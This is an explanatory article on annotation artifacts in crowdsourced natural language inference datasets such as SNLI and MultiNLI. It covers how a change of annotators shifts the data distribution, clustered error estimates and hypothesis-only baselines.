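# Annotation artifacts and distribution shift between rounds of dataset creation

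## How inference datasets are written and what a distribution shift is

Annotation artifacts are patterns in a dataset that come from annotators' instructions and shortcuts rather than from the task itself. They arise when researchers pay people to write text for a dataset. The best-studied case is natural language inference (NLI), the task of determining whether one piece of text follows from another. Models trained on such a dataset learn the writers' habits along with the task. When different people write a later test set, those habits change. Researchers studying robustness often call the new test set out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different probability distribution than the training data.

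### One premise, three hypotheses

An NLI example has a premise, which is the given text, and a hypothesis, which is judged against it. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because a dog can't run and sit at once. The instructions told annotators to use the caption and what they knew about the world, so the standard is everyday judgement rather than formal proof.

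The dog example comes from the guidelines for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,152 such pairs built on photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, took part. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three alternative captions in separate text fields: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

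Workers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. This produces a balanced dataset quickly, but it means that every contradiction in SNLI is someone's answer to the request "write something false about this picture", and a person who gets that request hundreds of times will probably settle on a method. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named the resulting patterns in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* and attributed them to the framing of the task. They suspected that the example about dogs in the instructions had also influenced workers, since "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses in SNLI. A classifier that never saw a premise could label about 67% of the test hypotheses correctly.

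Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same procedure for MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs. The premises come from ten genres of written and spoken English, including travel guides, telephone conversations and fiction. They recruited 387 annotators through a different platform and wrote five versions of the prompt to suit the genres. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses both corpora to evaluate large language models.

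### Writers and validators

"Annotator" covers two jobs here. A writer composes the hypothesis, and a validator reads the finished pair and chooses a label for it.

For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues sent about 57,000 pairs, a tenth of the corpus, to four validators each. Some workers in an early batch guessed at random, so the researchers deleted that work and restricted the job to about 30 people they trusted. A pair's "gold" label is the one that got at least three of five votes, counting the writer's intended label as one vote. It matched the writer's label in 91.2% of the validated pairs and differed in 6.8%; the remaining 2% had no majority. MultiNLI's figures are close to these, though Williams and colleagues validated only the development and test sets. In both corpora, the great majority of training pairs carry the label the writer intended, which nobody else has checked.

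Validation catches wrong labels but not writers' habits, because validators judge one sentence pair at a time. For example, one SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the writer's contradiction was that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". A validator will rightly confirm the label, but has no reason to notice if the same writer also used "not" in the previous forty contradictions.

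Much recent research on annotators concerns people who only label examples, so it is easy to overlook how they differ from people who write them. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report on a shared task about modelling disagreement between annotators, reports that every annotator in its test sets had also appeared in training or development, so the task did not directly measure generalisation to new labellers. Results about labellers are also weak evidence about writers, because a labeller's habits appear in the labels while a writer's appear in the text itself.

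### A few people write a great deal

For *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) obtained the writers' identifiers for three datasets: the matched part of MultiNLI (explained below) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts and percentages.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Mean per writer | Share of the five most productive |
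|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (matched) | 402,517 | 380 | about 1,060 | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | about 65 | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | about 84 | 70% |

The common claim that a handful of workers write most of a crowdsourced dataset is true of the two question-answering sets, where five people wrote more than half of the examples. MultiNLI is less concentrated, but its five most productive writers, out of 380, still wrote 22% of the examples, compared with the 1.3% they would have written if everyone had contributed equally. The most productive writer alone wrote 9.6%, or nearly 39,000 hypotheses.

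Researchers usually make a test set by holding back a random sample. If they hold back 10,000 of those MultiNLI examples, about 960 will be by that one writer, and the model will have trained on tens of thousands of sentences by the same person. Both NLI corpora keep each premise text in only one of the training, development and test sets, but neither paper describes such a rule for writers. Geva and colleagues recommended an annotator-disjoint split, in which nobody contributes to both training and test data, after experiments suggested that models can learn individual writers' patterns as well as the task.

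Two later datasets changed the writer's job. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), collected three rounds of data in which writers tried to produce hypotheses that a current model would misjudge. They reserved some writers for the test set alone. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, had the language model GPT-3 draft new pairs modeled on difficult MultiNLI examples, then asked crowdworkers to label the pairs and optionally revise them. People revised only 3.54% of the resulting 107,885 examples, so their role was mostly to validate what GPT-3 had written.

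### When two datasets have different distributions

A dataset is a sample, and behind it one can imagine a probability distribution that gives every possible example some chance of turning up. Write x for the input, here the premise and hypothesis together, and y for the label. The joint distribution then has two factors, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses to classify the ways in which training and test data can differ:

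p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The first factor describes which pairs occur and how often, and the second describes which label a given pair receives. Test data are in-distribution when both factors are the same as in training, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when either differs. MultiNLI's "matched" test set is about as close to in-distribution as practice allows, because Williams and colleagues drew it at random from the same five genres as the training set.

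Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays put. MultiNLI has an example built in. Its "mismatched" test set takes premises from five genres that are absent from training, such as letters and face-to-face conversations, and the three labels mean what they meant before. (The cost was tiny: the best of the three models in the original paper scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched one. Both sets drew on the same group of annotators.)

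A change of writers can produce covariate shift even when the genre stays the same. Suppose one group writes 100 hypotheses for each label and uses "not" in 30 of the contradictions, 5 of the neutral sentences and 5 of the entailments. A hypothesis containing "not" is then a contradiction three times out of four. A second group works from the same captions but uses "not" in 10 hypotheses for each label, so the word no longer helps predict the label. The correct label for any given pair is unchanged, since "The dogs are not running" contradicts the premise about the dogs whichever group wrote it. But a model that relied on the word will do worse on the second group's data, because "not" was a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being part of what makes the label correct. Gururangan and colleagues likewise pointed out that real artifacts skew the sample without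 making any individual example wrong.

Labelling shift is a change in p(y | x), so that the same pair gets a different label. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair in which one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences must describe the same event, but neutral if they may describe different boats. Two datasets whose guidelines differ on this point will label the pair differently, and a model cannot match both labels however good it is at inference. SNLI reduces the problem by tying both sentences to a single photo, though Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that some cases remain.

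People can also disagree under the same guidelines. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) cites a re-annotation of RTE1, an early NLI dataset, in which the new labels differed substantially from the originals. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) counts disagreement between annotators over the same input as a shift in p(y | x). That is reasonable if each annotator is a separate source of data. But if one pool of people labels both the training and the test set, their disagreement makes p(y | x) equally uncertain in both, so there is no shift. Labelling shifts between rounds only if the new pool tends to label the same inputs differently from the old one.

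"Label shift" has two meanings in this literature. The 2022 review uses it, or "concept shift", for a change in p(y | x). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses it for a change in only p(y), the overall share of each label, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) also define it by p(y) in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*. Calling a change in p(y | x) "labelling shift" avoids the ambiguity. The share of each label can also differ between datasets. SNLI and MultiNLI are balanced because annotators were asked to write one hypothesis per label, whereas only about 15% of WANLI's training examples are contradictions.

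### Different, and different enough to matter

By the formal definition, almost any new test set is OOD, because the definition sets no minimum size for a shift and two groups of writers will hardly ever use "not" at exactly the same rate. In practice, researchers use looser criteria. Li and colleagues count text by different "authors or annotators" as a different genre, and hence as a shifted domain. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, includes a close parallel to new NLI writers. It trains a sentiment classifier on reviews by 11,856 Yelp users and uses reviews by 1,600 other users as the OOD test. Liu and colleagues called their test sets OOD because other people had built them independently of the training data. The 2022 review uses the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume a shift without verifying it or grounding it in earlier research.

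*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) says there is little consensus on what "out-of-distribution" formally means. It separates semantic features, which correlate with the label, from background features such as genre or style, which do not. Artifacts don't fit neatly into either category. The word "not" looks like style, yet it correlates strongly with the label in the first group's data above. Li and colleagues put such cases in a separate class, "biased features", which are irrelevant to the true task but predictive in the training data.

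The experiments in the 2021 paper also show that two datasets can be easy to tell apart even when a model trained on one performs well on the other. A simple word-count classifier separated short movie reviews from Yelp business reviews almost perfectly, scoring 99.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Yet a sentiment model trained on the movie reviews scored 0.6 points higher on the Yelp reviews than on its own test data. SNLI and MultiNLI were about as easy to separate (99.7), but a model trained on SNLI lost 12.2 points on MultiNLI. Any harm from a difference between datasets therefore has to be measured separately from the difference itself.

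It is well documented that NLI models lose accuracy when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six neural models and found that every one had trouble when the test set came from another corpus made for the same task. But moving from SNLI to MultiNLI changes the source texts, the prompts, the crowdsourcing platform and the writers all at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it. If the source texts, the instructions and the meaning of the labels stay fixed, and only the writers or only the collection round (one pass of dataset creation) changes, is the new test set a meaningfully different distribution, and does a model trained on the old data do worse on it?

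## Theory: why a change of writers changes the distribution

In theory, new writers change the distribution whenever their habits differ from the old writers', even if the source texts, the instructions and the meaning of the labels stay the same. Whether a model then loses accuracy depends on which habits changed and whether the model relied on them.

### Writing the data as a mixture

Every NLI hypothesis has a writer. Call the writer z, as Geva and colleagues do, and let w(z) be the share of the dataset that z writes. In a design like SNLI's, researchers supply the premise and ask for one hypothesis per label, so neither the premise nor the label depends on who is writing. The writer controls only the hypothesis. The probability of a complete example is then a weighted sum over writers, which statisticians call a mixture:

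p(premise, hypothesis, label) = Σ_z w(z) · p(premise) · p(label) · p(hypothesis | premise, label, z)

The last factor is the probability that writer z, given this premise and asked for this label, will write this sentence, so it describes z's habits. The weights w(z) change if the same people contribute in different proportions, and the sum gains terms for the habits of any new writers who join. The factors for the premise and the label stay the same.

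If every pair has exactly one correct label and writers never make mistakes, p(label | premise, hypothesis) is the same for every group of writers, so replacing the writers produces a pure covariate shift. But p(label | hypothesis), the chance of a label given the hypothesis alone, can still change a great deal, and a model that ignores the premise learns this distribution.

The assumption fails for ambiguous pairs. Suppose one group of writers produces pairs like the one about boats sinking in different oceans three times as often when asked for a contradiction as when asked for a neutral sentence, while a second group produces them equally often for both. Such pairs will be labelled "contradiction" 75% of the time in the first group's data and 50% in the second's, which is a labelling shift. Validators can reduce this shift by relabelling both sets under one guideline.

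The formula also separates habits that all writers share from habits that vary between them. If the instructions lead everyone to put "not" in 60% of contradictions, that habit is present in every term of the sum, and replacing the writers won't remove it. Changing the writers shifts the distribution only through annotator bias, the habits that differ from person to person. A test set by new writers can therefore contain most of the old artifacts, and a model that relies on them will still score well.

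In real collections, the premise can also depend on z. If some writers work mostly on travel guides and others on fiction, changing the writers also changes the subject matter.

### A worked example

A simplified example task has two labels, contradiction and entailment, each making up half of the data. Writer A puts "not" in 60% of her contradictions and 5% of her entailments. Writer B puts it in 10% of each. Without using the premise, a model has learned the rule "if the hypothesis contains 'not', answer contradiction; otherwise answer entailment".

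On A's data, the rule correctly labels 60% of the contradictions and the 95% of entailments that lack "not", for an average of 77.5%. On B's data, it correctly labels 10% of the contradictions and 90% of the entailments, for an average of 50%, which is no better than guessing.

| Test data | "not" in contradictions | "not" in entailments | Share of hypotheses with "not" that are contradictions | Accuracy of the rule |
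|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 60% | 5% | 92.3% | 77.5% |
| Writer B | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Random split, 90% A and 10% B | 55% | 5.5% | 90.9% | 74.75% |

Now suppose that A wrote 90% of the dataset and B wrote the rest, and that the researchers hold back a random sample as their test set. The rule scores 74.75% on it. B's examples lower the score by less than three points, so the researchers couldn't tell from the score that the rule is useless on B's examples. They would see this if they tested the rule on B's examples alone.

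New writers can also raise the score. If a writer C put "not" in 90% of contradictions and 5% of entailments, the same rule would have an accuracy of 92.5% on C's examples, even though C's distribution also differs from A's. A model that compared the two sentences would do equally well on all three writers' examples, provided that they were otherwise equally hard.

### Few writers make a noisy test set

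If researchers test only on new writers, the result depends partly on whom they happen to recruit. With ten thousand examples by B, they could measure the rule's accuracy on B very precisely, but they would learn little about its accuracy on new writers in general, since the next recruit might be C.

Survey statisticians know this problem as clustered sampling. Items come in groups, and items in the same group resemble each other, so each extra item from a group adds less information than an item from a new group would. The standard measure of the cost is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for groups of equal size:

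design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

Here m is the number of examples per writer. The intraclass correlation r measures how similar two examples by the same writer are in whether the model gets them right. If r is 0, the design effect is 1 and the grouping doesn't matter. If r is 1, the design effect is m, and each writer's m examples count as a single observation.

Suppose a model scores 75% on 1,000 test examples by 10 new writers, with 100 examples each, and the within-writer correlation r is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the test set is only as informative as about 168 independent examples. The usual 95% confidence interval, which treats all 1,000 as independent, is about ±2.7 points, while the corrected one is about ±6.5 points. If 100 writers had contributed 10 examples each, the corrected interval would be about ±3.2 points.

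The design effect is sensitive to r. The education paper reports that most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. In the ten-writer example, an r of 0.01 gives a design effect of about 2, and an r of 0.20 gives nearly 21. In both cases, recruiting more writers helps more than asking each writer for more examples. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* applies the same reasoning to its own design, where adding sampling units is more efficient than examining more people in each.

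Researchers who know which writer produced each example can estimate the uncertainty without guessing r. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors for language model evaluations. If s_i is the score on example i, s̄ is the mean score and n is the number of examples, then

(clustered SE)² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different examples i and j from the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. The products are mostly positive when a cluster's examples tend to be all easy or all hard, and that widens the error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in many languages, it was 1.88 times as large, and on another reading test, RACE-H, only 1.10 times. These clusters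 are passages and translations rather than writers, so the ratios don't carry over directly, but they show how wrong the ordinary calculation can be.

In *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022) likewise treated annotators as a sample from a larger pool, though their annotators labelled images rather than writing text. They assumed that annotators are chosen independently for each item, and considered the assumption harmless as long as each person sees few items. NLI writing falls far short of that condition, since MultiNLI's writers produced more than 1,000 hypotheses each on average.

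### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Calling a test set OOD may mean that its distribution differs from the training set's, that a trained model loses accuracy on it, or simply that different people built the two sets independently (as in the WANLI study). These claims need different evidence, and any one can be true without the others.

A model that properly compares premise and hypothesis could score the same on A and B even though their distributions differ. Conversely, a model could by chance score five points lower on a new test set by ten writers from the same pool as before, even if the pool's habits had not changed. Two teams could also independently build datasets from the same captions and instructions and end up with nearly identical distributions, because the instructions shaped the writing more than the individual writers did.

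Independent construction is therefore a reason to expect a shift, but doesn't establish one. Some research assumes a shift by definition. For example, *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) describes an approach from causal machine learning in which data collected in different setups is treated as coming from different "environments", and so from different distributions. That assumption is sensible for designing a training method, but less useful for finding out whether new writers change the distribution.

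### What a drop in score is made of

A model can also score lower on a new test set because the old score was flattering. To separate the possible causes, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, used a decomposition from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), a study of image-recognition models. Call the old test set S and the distribution behind it D, and call the new ones S′ and D′. Let acc(S) be the model's accuracy on the test set, and acc(D) the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of examples from D. Then

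acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation always holds. (The 2020 paper writes it in terms of loss, but the logic is the same.)

The difference acc(S) − acc(D) is the adaptivity gap. Researchers tune and choose models partly by their scores on S, which favours models that happen to suit those particular examples. These models lose that advantage on a fresh test set. The gap also includes sampling error in S.

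The distribution gap, acc(D) − acc(D′), is the part of the accuracy drop that a change of writers can cause, but it also includes the effect of every other difference between the two collections.

The remaining term, acc(D′) − acc(S′), is the generalization gap, which comes from the luck of the draw in the new test set.

Suppose a model that uses the "not" rule scores 78% on the old test set, and its true accuracy on the mixture of A and B is 74.75%. On a new test set written by B, it scores 53%, and its true accuracy on B's examples is 50%. The 25-point drop consists of an adaptivity gap of 3.25 points, a distribution gap of 24.75 and a generalization gap of −3.

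In practice, researchers see only the 78% and the 53%, and they can't work out from one model's two scores how much of the drop belongs to each term. The 2019 image study therefore compared many models from a decade of research. Later models had benefited from more tuning on the same test set, so if adaptivity had caused the drops, their advantage over earlier models should have shrunk on the new data. It grew instead, and the study attributed the drops mainly to a distribution gap. Miller and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for the question-answering dataset SQuAD, where models lost only 1.5 points on average on a rebuilt test set.

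They considered the generalization gap small, with an average confidence interval of ±0.6 points on the rebuilt set. That width is reasonable for thousands of independent examples, but in SQuAD several questions share each passage. Miller's 2024 paper on error bars lists it among the evaluations that need a cluster correction for this reason, so the interval is probably too narrow. For a test set written by a handful of new people, the generalization gap could easily be several points, and a reader could mistake it for a distribution gap.

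### Competency problems

The worked example was based on the assumption that "not" is a spurious cue. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a general and very strict criterion: any correlation between a single feature and the label in a language understanding task is spurious. They defined a competency problem as a task in which p(label | feature) is uniform for each individual feature. Each word should therefore appear equally often with every label, which in SNLI means one third of the time with each of the three labels.

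They reason that context can reverse the contribution of any word. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The correlation reflects how often people use the word in particular ways, and a test of understanding should remove it. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately.

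The criterion leads to a simple statistical test. Take a word that appears n times, and let p̂ be the share of those appearances that carry a given label. If p₀ is the share expected without bias, compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where z is now a test statistic rather than a writer. A large value means that chance is a poor explanation for the skew. Suppose a word appears in 100 SNLI examples, of which 40 are contradictions. With p₀ = 1/3, z is about 1.4, which is unremarkable. If it appears in 10,000 examples with 4,000 contradictions, the skew is the same but z is about 14. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary and corrected for the number of tests, which puts the threshold at about 5.

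The test found far more artifacts than earlier studies did. Those studies ranked words by the strength of their correlation with a label, which picked out extreme cases like "nobody". The test also flags common words that are only slightly skewed toward one label. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

To see whether models use such cues, they gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores against the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-scoring words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference was only 2.2 points for a model trained on RTE, an inference dataset roughly a hundredth the size, but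 that was also a different kind of model. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are very unnatural, so the experiment shows a leaning towards certain labels but not how much it affects the model's answers to full sentences.

The test is sensitive to n, so it flags many fewer words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole corpus, though the same people wrote both with the same habits. A larger dataset makes weak habits easier to detect without making them stronger, so a statistically certain artifact may have very little effect on accuracy.

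### Annotator bias as rejection sampling

Gardner and colleagues also modeled mathematically how the skew arises. They imagine a person drawing examples from an unbiased distribution, in which a word appears equally often with each label. Whenever the word appears with the "wrong" label, the person discards the example with probability r and draws again. (Here r is a rejection rate, not the intraclass correlation.) They claim only that the result resembles the biases found in real datasets, not that anyone writes this way.

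Suppose the unbiased distribution yields 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "amazing", and r is 0.75. The person keeps all the positive reviews and 25 of the negative ones, so 80% of the remaining reviews with "amazing" are positive. In general, the share is

p(label | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

which rises from one half when r is 0 to certainty when r is 1. Writer A, who uses "not" in twelve times as many contradictions as entailments, corresponds to a rejection rate of 11/12. Collecting more data from her only measures her bias more precisely, because n does not appear in the formula.

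Adding more writers can reduce the bias in a dataset. Gardner and colleagues extend the model by giving each annotator a separate list of rejection rates, one for each word. If those lists are unrelated, the biases tend to cancel as the number of annotators grows. In the worked example, A wrote 90% of the data, and 90.9% of hypotheses containing "not" were contradictions. If A had written 1% and people like B the rest, the figure would have been 51.3%, and predicting contradiction from "not" would have barely improved a model's accuracy.

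But shared instructions, common word usage and social prejudices push many people's rejection rates in the same direction, and adding more people doesn't remove those biases. Gardner and colleagues conclude that more annotators reduce the problem without solving it, though they present this part of the analysis as informal. Their conclusion agrees with the mixture model, in which averaging over writers removes only what differs between them.

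### Is every correlation really spurious?

The main objection to the competency criterion is that almost no real text could satisfy it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, showed why with a toy grammar that produces sentences such as "the pizza is delicious". Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. The sentiment depends on the verb phrase and the adjective but not on the subject.

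Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts positive sentiment, yet replacing it with "sushi" in any sentence leaves the sentiment unchanged. Eisenstein calls this counterfactual invariance. He considers cues that predict the label without affecting it the kind worth removing, because other reviewers may well have different tastes.

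"Delicious" can fail the competency criterion even if nobody is biased. Suppose people express both praise and criticism without negation 90% of the time. Then 90% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive, because "is delicious" is more common than "isn't delicious". For both the verb phrase and the adjective to pass, exactly half of the sentences for each sentiment would have to be negated. Even then, adding or removing a negation would flip the sentiment, so a word can pass the criterion while directly affecting the label.

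Eisenstein concludes that researchers can't identify a spurious cue from correlation alone and also need knowledge of the task. He expects word frequencies to vary between settings much more than word meanings do. A change of writers fits this pattern, since new writers may use "not" more or less often but will hardly change what it means.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to balancing the data until no word predicts the label, which is the remedy the criterion suggests. In their example training set of four phrases, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. But a model can still memorise the four word pairs, and a model that does so will label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

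One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on. But once every combination up to the length of the longest text is equally common with every label, a model can learn nothing from the data. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones. They also doubt that such balancing would be desirable, because people rely on default assumptions when context is missing. For example, someone told only that a friend received a gift will assume that the friend was pleased, and will usually be right.

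The appeal to defaults is stronger for sentiment than for NLI, because an NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, and there's usually little basis for judging it without the premise. But some correlations would exist in NLI data even without annotator bias. "There are animals outdoors" is true in many more situations than "Two brown puppies are chasing a red ball", so vague hypotheses will probably be entailed more often than specific ones, whoever writes them.

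"Not" is a hard case for both definitions. Adding it to a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so the label isn't invariant to it in the way that sentiment is invariant to "pizza". Eisenstein acknowledges that neither criterion singles out negation as suspicious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that have no bearing on the label from features the label depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. "Not" is of the second kind. Its meaning is relevant to inference, but how often it appears in contradictions depends on the people who wrote them. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also notes that negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced training data, but not in text produced under more natural conditions.

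How well a model handles a change of writers therefore depends on how much p(label | feature) varies between writers for the features it uses. A vague hypothesis may be a fairly reliable sign of entailment whoever writes it, and a model that uses it would then lose little accuracy on new writers. A cue specific to one writer, such as A's "not", fails when someone else writes the test.

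## What the hypothesis alone gives away

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always guesses the most common label. On SNLI, such classifiers are right about twice as often. Their success is the best-known evidence of annotation artifacts, and the words they rely on give some idea of which habits a new group of writers would share.

### How the test works

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, usually the hypothesis in NLI, and remove the rest from every training and test example. They train a model from scratch on what remains, then compare its accuracy on the reduced test set with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of giving every example the most common label.

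The test measures how much p(label | hypothesis) differs from an even split. A classifier that knew this distribution perfectly would choose the likeliest label for each hypothesis h, and its accuracy would be

best accuracy = Σ_h p(h) · max_label p(label | h)

Suppose 40% of hypotheses contain a cue that predicts the right label 90% of the time, and the other 60% contain no information about which of the three labels is correct. The best possible accuracy from the hypothesis alone is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 56%. Real classifiers learn the distribution imperfectly, so apart from sampling error, their scores are a lower bound on this best possible accuracy.

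Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where the majority-class baseline is 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

Two other papers reported similar results in 2018. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, got 63.3% on SNLI with a simple Naive Bayes classifier that used only single words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% with a neural network that reads the words in order. In 2019, Feng and colleagues got 70.1% with BERT, a much stronger pretrained language model. The small gain from Naive Bayes to BERT suggests that most of the signal is in individual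 words and short phrases.

Newer measurements vary more. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained model, and got 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, compared with 89.4% from both sentences. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) used the same architecture but reported hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table, so neither figure is reliable. The SNLI data haven't changed, so a lower score from a particular model doesn't mean that the dataset's cues have weakened.

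### The words and phrases behind the score

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Rare words can get high values by luck, so the researchers used add-100 smoothing, which adds 100 to each count. If a word appears 10 times, always in contradictions, its smoothed contradiction count is 110 out of 310, or 35%, barely above one third. If it appears 1,784 times, always in contradictions, the smoothed share is still 90%.

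The top words for entailment in SNLI were "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal". Writers seem to have replaced specific words with general ones ("guitar" with "instrument") and exact numbers with phrases like "at least". Neutral hypotheses tended to contain adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" and superlatives such as "first" and "favorite", which add a plausible detail that the premise doesn't confirm. Contradictions contained "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping" and "cat". "Cat" probably appears because many of the photos show dogs.

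Poliak and colleagues suggest that "sleeping" is associated with contradiction because the captions mostly describe people doing things, so a writer can contradict almost any of them by saying that the person is asleep. Three of the ten contradiction words they list refer to sleep, and another four ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") deny that someone or something is there.

No single word explains much of the 67%. "Sleeping" appears in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that workers used many different strategies. Phrases can be more reliable than words. Román Jaimes counted two-word phrases in SNLI's training data, including these:

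| Phrase | Occurrences | Label it predicts | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | contradiction | 100% |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | contradiction | 86% |
| a cat | 1,718 | contradiction | 85% |
| a human | 1,236 | entailment | 93% |
| is outdoors | 1,554 | entailment | 88% |
| tall human | 587 | neutral | 100% |
| for his | 1,764 | neutral | 83% |

Most English speakers would write "tall man" or "tall woman", but "tall human" appears 587 times and "tall humans" another 364, almost always in neutral hypotheses. One writer or a few writers seem to have repeated a formula, replacing "man" with "human" and adding an adjective that the caption doesn't support. Confirming this would require counts by writer. "Is sleeping" is a more obvious choice, since it is an easy way to contradict a caption, and many people could have thought of it independently. A new group of writers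 would probably still write about sleeping people but rarely about tall humans.

In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched for longer patterns, including ones with gaps. In SNLI, 96.4% of hypotheses containing "A human" are entailments, but when one word comes between "A" and "human", 94.1% are neutral. A classifier using only such patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, close to the 67.2% they got with fastText.

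Hypothesis length is also a cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Some writers may have produced entailments by deleting words from the premise, since every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI, possibly because of its wider range of genres.

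### Cues that come from the instructions

New writers will share some of these habits if the instructions encouraged them. Besides "animals" and "outdoors", SNLI's writers probably also picked up patterns from the neutral and contradiction sentences in the guidelines' dog example. The neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and Gururangan and colleagues found that purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses. The contradiction has the pets "sitting on a couch". In a later sample of about a quarter of SNLI's training pairs, "couch" appears 477 times, and 81% of those hypotheses are contradictions.

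The match suggests that the dog example may have influenced what annotators wrote, but nobody collected a version of SNLI without it for comparison. A person asked to contradict a caption about an outdoor activity might think of a couch anyway.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, tested this kind of influence more directly, though not on NLI. They examined the instructions for 14 language datasets, most of them for question answering, and identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples followed that pattern, as did 60.5% of the data workers then wrote. In QUOREF, a reading comprehension dataset, about 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, as did about 59% of the collected questions.

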